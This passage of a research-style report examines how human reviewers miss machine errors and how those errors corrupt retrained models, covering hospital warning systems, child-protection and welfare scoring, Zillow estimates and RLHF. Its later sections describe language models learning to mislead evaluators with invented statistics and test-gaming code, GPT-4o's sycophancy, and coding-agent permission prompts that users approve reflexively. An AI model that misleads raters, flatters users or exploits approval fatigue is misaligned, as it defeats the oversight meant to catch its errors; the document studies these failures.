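After one retraining, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the false positive rate rose from 56% to 73%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining but did not recover. In a recommender system simulated in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the prediction error also grew and then settled well away from zero.

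These figures come from the preprint of a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023 as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the model in the published version lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. The preprint's fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a relative loss of 39%, which matches the top of that range.

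Better checking would not prevent the damage done by correct predictions, but that damage may not explain the whole decline. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that some patients would die because staff neglected them after the model predicted survival, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of its correct survival predictions. If 10% of patients die, the mildest version of the simulation changes about 4.5 deaths per 1,000 patients into survivals and about four survivals into deaths. Neglect would then account for almost half of the altered labels, and careful staff could prevent it.

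Neglect may lower specificity particularly strongly. Patients who die of neglect look healthy in the data, so to catch 90% of recorded deaths the hospital has to lower the threshold and flag more healthy-looking patients. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no influence from the model, 0.48 when 5% of correct predictions saved the patient, and 0.41 when 50% did. The first drop, of 12 points, includes the effect of neglect. Raising the share of correct predictions that saved the patient from 5% to 50%, with neglect still at 1%, lowered specificity by only seven more points. This further drop supports the main argument of Vaid and colleagues, but measuring how much harm the first 5% did would require a run without neglect.

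Neglect might also explain why their remedies only partly worked. They tried marking patients whose care the model had influenced, and removing them from the training data. Both measures largely restored AUPRC, which summarises how many flagged patients die at different thresholds, but neither restored specificity. Removing patients treated after a warning does not address deaths among patients the model called safe. Removal also requires a record of which warnings staff acted on. Without one, the hospital might have to exclude everyone the model flagged.

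Training a new model on the same records does not avoid the problem. In another simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a different model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes prevented a death too. When 5% of correct warnings succeeded, only 18 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data, but specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. With so few changed labels, chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop. When 50% succeeded, AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but specificity fell to 0.54.

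According to the University of Michigan, Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep track of everyone whose care a prediction has influenced. They also advise developers to simulate a model's update schedule at each hospital before using it there.

### When a useful model appears to get worse

Preventing an outcome can make a model look less accurate even if nobody retrains it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the patient's blood pressure may stay normal, and the warning then looks like an overestimate of the risk.

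A 2026 simulation, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect on a fixed, published model. The researchers varied how often a warning led to extra treatment and how often that treatment prevented harm. As both rates approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model's real ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that mistook this fall for a real decline might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

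According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), some models harm patients through the treatment decisions they lead to, yet still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. A drop in this ability can even be a sign that the model is helping patients. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether patients are better off from AUC, which measures this ability, when it is calculated on recorded outcomes.

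When a model is retrained, this measurement problem causes errors in the next model. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias*, examine what happens when a new risk score replaces one that has been guiding treatment. The new score can rate patients as low-risk simply because the old one led to extra care for them, as in the earlier readmission example.

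One possible remedy is to give the new model the earlier prediction as an input, so that it can learn how predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that this greatly improved accuracy in some simulations where predictions shaped the outcomes. But the result depended heavily on the rule for choosing a prediction, and with a different rule the same model could steer people towards a chosen outcome. Vaid and colleagues had tried the simpler method of marking patients whose predictions staff had acted on, but their models relied too heavily on the mark and did worse on new patients.

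### A coin toss in place of a reviewer

How realistic the 2020 and 2022 simulations are depends on what the labels record. The worst case is hard to believe if the labels record deaths in intensive care, because clinicians would have to withdraw treatment from every patient the model wrongly predicts will die, and all of those patients would have to die as a result. The 2022 paper acknowledges that clinicians may reject a prediction and that a patient may survive a wrong decision. The simulations are more realistic for reviewed labels, because an error that a reviewer accepts enters the database whatever happens to the patient.

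For diagnoses, however, assuming that only false alarms change labels is unrealistic, because missed tumours lead to wrong labels too. Adam and colleagues argue that their results would also hold if missed cases changed labels instead of false alarms, but they did not simulate both at once. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that wrong AI predictions increased both unnecessary treatment and failure to treat. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians still failed to treat patients more often than when they worked without AI.

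The simulated clinicians also decide at random, so at a trust level of 0.5 they are as likely to reject a very convincing false alarm as an obvious one. Real reviewers catch some kinds of errors much more often than others, as the experiment with emission figures showed. Suppose two kinds of false alarm are equally common, and reviewers correct 90% of one and 10% of the other. They correct half of the errors overall, but 90% of the labels for the harder kind remain wrong. A simulation with a trust level of 0.5 would make half of the labels wrong for each kind, so it would probably underestimate how firmly the next model learns the harder error. For the same reason, ordinary human checking that corrects half of the errors probably helps no more than correcting half of them at random.

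The simulations also leave out the harm that clinicians' distrust can cause. Adam and colleagues' rule for updating labels keeps the positive label on every truly positive case, however sceptical the clinician is. Real reviewers do reject correct alarms, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, and those rejections would put missed diagnoses into the training data. The simulations therefore support teaching clinicians to recognise particular errors more strongly than making them generally suspicious.

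Reviewers also differ in care and skill. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training clinical AI on doctors' overrides, considers a doctor who accepts 95% of recommendations without critical evaluation. These acceptances contain almost no information, but early in training the system gives them the same weight as informed ones. Giving more weight to the most capable doctors could help, but if those doctors share a bias, the system learns it faster. Simulations that treat reviews as independent coin tosses leave out such shared biases.

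A more realistic simulation would use a separate correction rate for each kind of error, measured in experiments with real reviewers, and would include cases where reviewers override correct decisions. It would also need a realistic estimate of how often a warning changes the outcome. Researchers can get this only from hospitals that have used an early-warning system, such as CHARTwatch in Toronto.

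## Records from hospitals, welfare agencies and markets

Simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to a model's output. Records from systems in daily use contain real responses, but they rarely show which outputs were wrong. A study of such records therefore usually covers only one or two of the steps by which a missed error leads to a worse model.

### Early warnings on a Toronto ward

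CHARTwatch runs on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour it uses patients' age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs to rate their risk of deterioration as low, medium or high. When it rates a patient's risk as high, the doctors and the charge nurse get an alert on their phones, according to *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022). The charge nurse tries to assign more experienced nurses to high-risk patients. The palliative care team gets a daily list of new high-risk patients and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

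The developers trained the model to predict four events: death on the ward, transfer to intensive care, transfer to a small unit for sicker patients, and transfer to palliative care. Staff decide on the transfers, so an alert may add an event to the record by prompting a transfer to palliative care. It may also remove an event by preventing a death.

The hospital's researchers worked with Adam and Goldenberg, from the team behind the 2020 and 2022 simulations, to find out whether the hospital could safely retrain the model on such records. Their poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues), combined a simulation with a survey of clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and a review of the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated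 with what they did next.

These answers do not give a correction rate. Clinicians disagreed with 34% of alerts, while 73% of the admissions with an alert in the first 19 months of use had none of the four events. But a doctor can reasonably agree that a patient is at high risk even if the patient then stays well, and some patients may have stayed well because of the alert.

Colacci and colleagues needed to know how often an alert changed what happened to the patient. They call this the effective intervention rate and judged 10% to be closest to what they had observed. The number of alerts and the clinicians' answers are measurements, but this rate is partly a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the alert. The researchers do not explain in the poster how they decided that an alert had changed what happened.

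The evidence that retraining causes harm comes entirely from simulation. Colacci and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on records altered at assumed rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, with the model catching 70% of events. For CHARTwatch, the AUC changed by less than 2% per retraining, but the changes added up. If 2% means 0.02, five retrainings could lower an AUC of 0.76 to 0.66 at worst. The hospital might not notice a drop of 0.02 from one version to the next.

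This is much less damage than Vaid and colleagues found in their mildest simulation, where AUC fell by eight points after one retraining. Yet the Toronto simulation removed 7% of events from the record (70% × 10%), while theirs removed 4.5% of deaths (90% × 5%). The two results are not strictly comparable because the models and patients differed. Vaid and colleagues also added deaths from neglect among patients whom the model had classified as safe, and the Toronto poster describes no such deaths. This difference fits the suspicion that neglect caused much of the damage in the earlier simulation.

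Before retraining, Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no event, and concluded that this may help. The method discards many good labels. If 27 of 100 patients with alerts have an event, and alerts prevented one event in ten, 30 would have had an event without the alerts. The hospital would remove 73 patients to eliminate three misleading records. Every remaining patient with an alert would have an event, so the next model could learn that such patients always deteriorate. Removing all patients with alerts, as Adam and colleagues did in their simulations, avoids this distortion but also discards the 27 real events.

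### A fault in a child-protection score

The strongest field evidence that reviewers can resist a machine's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. The score combines predictions of whether the child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the placement score was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

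The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so the model could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory flag.

The fault created a natural experiment. Normally, worrying cases get high scores, so a researcher can't tell whether a worker responded to the score or to the case. Because of the fault, two families with the same correct score could have different scores on the screen. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with those displayed. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

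Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the software flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the correct score would not have flagged. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong flags and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones, even though rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval. The difference is modest. Rejecting a right flag was not necessarily a mistake, because workers also had to consider things outside the score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

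The difference was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The displayed score made little difference to how often workers investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory flag, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, workers showed no such caution except in the highest range. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland that also found that the direction of the error mattered, though judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high and to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

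Home visits suggest that the hotline workers were often right. When they sent an underestimated case in the 11 to 15 range for investigation, the social worker who visited the family accepted it for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. A home visit is much better evidence than a recalculated score, but only the calls that workers chose to investigate led to one, so nobody knows how many of the other children needed help.

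De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for these results. Workers had heard the call, which the model had not used. They could also open the county's data system, where the family's history was still correct. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who started later would do as well. The software displayed only a score, not its inputs. If it had listed them, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

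This doesn't prove that workers noticed errors in particular scores. Workers who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. But the share of high-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards, so they did not ignore the score completely. Most likely, they gave it some weight but relied more on the call and the records.

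The fault also made errors unusually easy to correct, because the model's inputs were wrong and workers could find the right ones in a few clicks. When the inputs are right and the model's assessment of a family is still wrong, the records may mislead the worker too, as the students' profiles misled the forecasters in the Zurich experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether reviewers miss errors but did not study retraining. The developers had trained the model on calls from 2010 to 2014, before the tool could influence anyone.

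### Job centres that accepted 99.4% of profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It added up points for 24 facts about each person, some from registration and others from an interview in which a clerk chose among fixed answers. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that about 2% of people were in profile I, for those who needed little help, 65% were in profile II and 33% were in profile III. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of support, and those in profile III could get very little.

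Clerks could change the profile if they entered a justification. They changed 0.6% of profiles in the first six months, according to ministry data reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021). In 32% of offices, nobody changed any profiles. Of all clerks, 51.7% made no changes, though this alone would not be surprising. Even if all clerks were equally careful, one who profiled 100 people would have a 55% chance of changing none of them at a 0.6% override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think that changes probably became more common in later years.

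AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The second reason points to a gap in the formula c = v × d, which assumes that reviewers correct every error they find. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one staff member in each of 190 job centres about what they did when a profile seemed wrong:

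| When the profile seemed wrong, staff corrected it | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

A third of them usually or always kept a profile they believed to be wrong. The formula therefore needs a third factor, the chance that a reviewer who finds an error corrects it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, likewise argues that research has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

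Clerks sometimes overrode the algorithm for reasons other than correcting an error. Niklas describes some clerks who treated the computer as the final decision-maker, some who used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some who changed it to match what the unemployed person wanted. Changes of the last kind may have helped people get support, but they would be poor evidence of where the algorithm had gone wrong.

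### What an override rate reveals

As the earlier formula for the agreement rate implies, an override rate of 0.6% could come from a nearly perfect algorithm or from clerks who hardly checked a poor one. It does set an upper limit on the correction rate, because corrections cannot outnumber overrides. The correction rate can be at most the override rate divided by the algorithm's error rate:

| If the share of wrong profiles was | Clerks corrected at most |
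|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100% of them |
| 2% | 30% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% |

Choosing between these rows requires evidence about the algorithm from a source other than the clerks' acceptances, and some exists for Poland. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined how the ministry had built the algorithm and concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of its analyses. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres in a government evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work.

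This makes the first row very unlikely, but it does not show which of the others is right. Nobody recorded what profile each person should have had, and experts might disagree about it. The evidence indicates that clerks left most of the errors in place, but it is not enough to establish a specific correction rate.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may be dismissing alerts unread, which is no more of a check than accepting every profile unread. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a systematic review, quotes a hospital study in which nurses ignored most of the alerts from a warning system. The software then repeated those alerts for the same patients, which gave the nurses more alerts that needed no action.

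The override rates in Allegheny and Poland also differ for reasons other than how carefully staff reviewed the decisions. Allegheny County could investigate only about 45% of calls, so its hotline workers could not have followed every high score without dropping other cases. A Polish clerk could accept every profile and still finish the day's work.

The Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support for people in profile III helped to perpetuate their unemployment. Wrongly placing someone there could therefore have prolonged the unemployment that the profile predicted, and a model trained on the records would have learned partly from the effect of withholding help. The ministry never trained such a model with this system. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use, and the government decided to abolish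 profiling by December 2019.

### House prices that follow an estimate

The property website Zillow displays an estimated value, the Zestimate, for each home. Nobody is assigned to review these estimates, but buyers and sellers can choose whether to take them into account. Zillow then uses sale prices to update its algorithm. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) measured how much of an error in the Zestimate passes into sale prices, and how much of an error in sale prices passes into later Zestimates.

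To separate the Zestimate's influence from everything else that makes a home expensive, they used changes in the Zestimate caused by Zillow's algorithm updates rather than by anything about the home. On average, 15% of such a change passed into the sale price, so a Zestimate that was $10,000 higher raised the expected price by $1,500. For the second half of the loop, they found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. This second result is a correlation, and part of it may reflect growing demand for that kind of home.

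Together, the two figures suggest that an isolated error fades quickly. A Zestimate that is $10,000 too high adds $1,500 to the sale price, and 20% of that, or $300, reaches the Zestimates of similar homes. Even if Zillow overvalued all the similar homes by $10,000 and then based its next estimates entirely on their sale prices, the error would shrink to $1,500 and then to $225. Malik and Manzoor therefore say their model does not predict price bubbles.

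The danger in their model comes from the way the algorithm's accuracy is measured. Write v for the price a home would fetch without any estimate, z for the Zestimate and α for people's reliance on it. The expected sale price is then

p = (1 − α)v + αz

Zillow cannot observe v, the price a home would sell for without the Zestimate's influence, so it compares the Zestimate, z, with the actual sale price, p. This gap is only (1 − α) times the real error, where α is the weight of the Zestimate in the sale price. Suppose v is $400,000 and the Zestimate is $410,000. If α is 15%, the home sells for $401,500, and Zillow records an error of $8,500 instead of $10,000. The algorithm then seems more accurate than it is, so the site displays a narrower range around its estimates. In the model, buyers and sellers respond by relying on the estimates more. If α rises to 50%, the recorded error falls to $5,000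 and the displayed range narrows further.

If nothing interrupts this process, α reaches 100%. Every home then sells for its Zestimate, and the recorded error is zero. New errors still enter the estimates because buyers' tastes change and each estimate is based on a limited number of sales. Sale prices no longer correct these errors, just as reviewed labels don't correct a model's errors when the reviewer accepts everything. Prices eventually bear no relation to what people would have paid without the algorithm.

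Malik and Manzoor state that their data support the model's two assumptions, that people rely on the Zestimate and that recent sales change it, but do not confirm its conclusion. Reliance was 15%, far below 100%. They found that reliance varies with the width of the displayed range, as the model requires. They also note that in the three months after a major update of the algorithm in June 2021, the average gap between Zestimates and sale prices fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. They suggest that Zillow may have been correcting earlier overconfidence, but it may just have changed how it calculates the range.

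The study therefore measures people's reliance and gives correlational evidence that prices feed back into the estimates, but the harm to later versions is only theoretical. Malik and Manzoor consider several ways for a platform to correct the overconfidence, all of which limit how many buyers and sellers see the estimates. If a home's buyers had not seen its Zestimate, the sale price would be an independent label, but the platform has little reason to hide a feature that attracts visitors.

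### When nobody observes the right answer

The fault in Allegheny and the updates at Zillow both changed a machine's output without changing the family or the home, so researchers did not need to know the right answer to measure how far people followed the output. To measure how often people were right to follow it, researchers would need an answer that the machine had not influenced, and for many decisions none exists. There is no record of what a home would have sold for in a market without estimates, or of how a patient treated after a warning would have fared without treatment.

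The performance figures for CHARTwatch are hard to interpret because its alerts may have changed the outcomes it was supposed to predict. For death and transfer to intensive care, its AUC fell from 0.786 in silent testing to 0.759 in use. When Pou-Prom and colleagues counted all four events, the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.768. The fall could mean that the model got worse or that alerts saved some patients, while the rise could mean that it got better or that alerts prompted some of the transfers. The pandemic also changed who was on the ward, and both differences are small enough that chance may have contributed.

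Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) add in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that some outcomes, such as a second cancer, take a long time to appear. While it waits for them, a hospital can monitor the model's inputs with control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. The charts could detect a sudden run of zeros like the one in Allegheny without any outcome data, but they would not detect a model that produced wrong results from correct inputs.

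Hospitals can sometimes recover part of the missing information with statistics. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid monitoring is still possible if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally at risk, or if the difference in their risk stays constant over time. The hospital can then judge the model by its untreated patients. Records alone cannot establish that either condition holds, because doctors often treat patients for reasons they never write down. The paper's simulations also examine how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat almost everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain to show whether the high scores were right.

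A randomised trial, in which only some wards receive the warnings, would show how often warnings change outcomes without relying on such conditions. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a handful of rigorous trials of this kind, and many studies only compare outcomes before and after a system is introduced. Even a perfect trial would give only an average effect. It might show that warnings saved 30 patients in a year, but not which 30 of the patients who went home well, so the hospital still could not correct their labels before retraining.

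## Ratings and approvals in the training of language models

Developers of language models pay people, called raters, to judge outputs so that they can train on the judgements. In hospitals and job centres, by contrast, people review a machine's outputs because each case needs a decision, and any later use of their answers for training is a by-product. The developers' method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more likely to write whatever raters approve of. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of error, training can therefore make that error more common.

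### From a comparison to a trained model

As described earlier, raters give preference feedback by marking the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, s, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + exp(s(A) − s(B)))

Tuning the language model towards high scores takes far more answers than raters could read, so the reward model stands in for them.

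Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a laptop. The shop's terms allow 30 days for most goods but 14 for computers. Answer A gives only the correct figure, 14 days. Answer B gives 30 days, quotes the general rule and adds a friendly sentence. A rater who reads the terms to the end chooses A, but one who never opens them chooses B because it looks better supported.

If the raters work like the earlier reviewer who checked 30% of outputs and found 80% of the errors in them, 24% choose A and 76% choose B. The reward model then learns to score B about 1.15 higher. Engineers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving far from the original language model. The best compromise between score and penalty is

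odds of B after training = odds of B before training × exp((s(B) − s(A)) / λ)

Suppose the model originally gave answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. With λ at 0.5, it gives the wrong answer, B, 87% of the time after training, more often than the raters chose it. If more than half of the raters had chosen A, the difference in scores would have changed sign and the same training would have made the right answer more common. The same threshold of one half applied to a classifier retrained on reviewed labels.

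The damage can spread to other questions, because the reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen. If raters often prefer answers with quotations, the model may learn to reward quotations, including invented ones. Annotators who check pre-filled labels can replace a wrong label with the right one, but a rater who compares two wrong answers can only choose the better one.

### An experiment on misled evaluators

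Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They used tasks with known answers so they could measure correctness and human approval separately.

For the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly in training, including some who agreed blindly with the model.

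Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, the other from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with 2.4 simple cases on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

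The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
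| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected, which corresponds to the correction rate, fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, from 53% to 30% in the second and from 70% to 52% in the third. The error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Evaluators in that condition also seem to have become more suspicious of right answers. If about half of the answers were right both before and after training, acceptance of right answers fell by about ten percentage points.

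Carelessness does not explain the drop. Evaluators on the reading task used the full three minutes for both models, and they earned $3 for a right decision but only $1.50 for a wrong one. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the formula c = v × d, people checked as much as before but noticed fewer of the errors when they did.

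The evaluators' comments suggest why. The trained reading model made up statistics that sounded relevant, while the details the original model made up were sometimes nonsense. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes began by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was easier to read and the evaluator could find the error.

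### A failed replication with a newer model

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model rarely had enough text to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the software cut them off after roughly 480. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86% and 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were never given the passage. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

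They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage and had the language model reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further test, they cut the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain why the original model became less accurate as its reward increased.

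Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories also cut texts short. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. This is a fair model of some raters, but an extreme one, because a reward model without the passage cannot find an error that only the passage reveals. If the language model cannot find the right answer either, it can raise its score only by arguing better.

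Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so their replication does not change the finding that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It does cast doubt on whether RLHF with adequate information would produce such models, but it covers only one of the three conditions. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

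*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support. It measured four kinds of misleading language in a model before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became more frequent. These figures count misleading language, though, and it may not always mislead the listener.

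Wen and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. A stronger model can find the right answer more often, which makes honesty a better way to earn reward, but it can also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer. The results do not show which effect is larger in today's models.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback has made real products misleading, but they distinguish user feedback from that of paid annotators. Annotators are supposed to check answers, whereas users often ask because they do not know the answer, and may press "thumbs up" because they like what they read.

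On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect, for example, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thus confirms that, in this case, approvals from daily use entered training.

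OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback, such as the thumbs-up signal, sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not give figures for how much each change contributed, so its account of the thumbs-up signal's role is an informed judgement.

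Before its release, the model did well on standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

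The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update was trained on. A model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Test sets labelled with a model's suggestions have the same weakness. The expert testers were closer to an independent check, but their vague sense that something was off was hard to weigh against favourable numbers.

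OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the quantitative results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback.

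OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with errors that users eventually discover. The customer in the laptop example will be annoyed when the shop refuses her return on day 20. But someone who quarrels with a friend after a chatbot encouraged it may never blame the advice.

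### Approvals in coding tools

People using coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, give many more approvals. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask permission by default before such actions. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Like the Polish clerks' acceptance rate, that figure alone does not show how many errors people catch, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but in many of those cases they probably preferred another approach rather than found an error.

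To measure the correction rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic classifier, the basis of the new "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped only six more, or 943 in total. Anthropic was announcing a product that replaces manual approval, so it stood to benefit from this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no code of their own to lose. A full comparison would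 also need the number of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each block, because a classifier can catch more dangerous commands by blocking more commands of every kind.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

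Many recorded permissions do not involve a new decision. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Labeling every executed command in a log as approved would mix careful decisions, reflexive clicks and commands that nobody saw.

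The announcement does not say that Anthropic uses these approvals to train Claude. The flagged sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis, but this does not mean that training treats approved commands as good examples. If a developer did treat them that way, and users behaved like the testers, 86% of commands as dangerous as the planted ones would enter the training data as acceptable.

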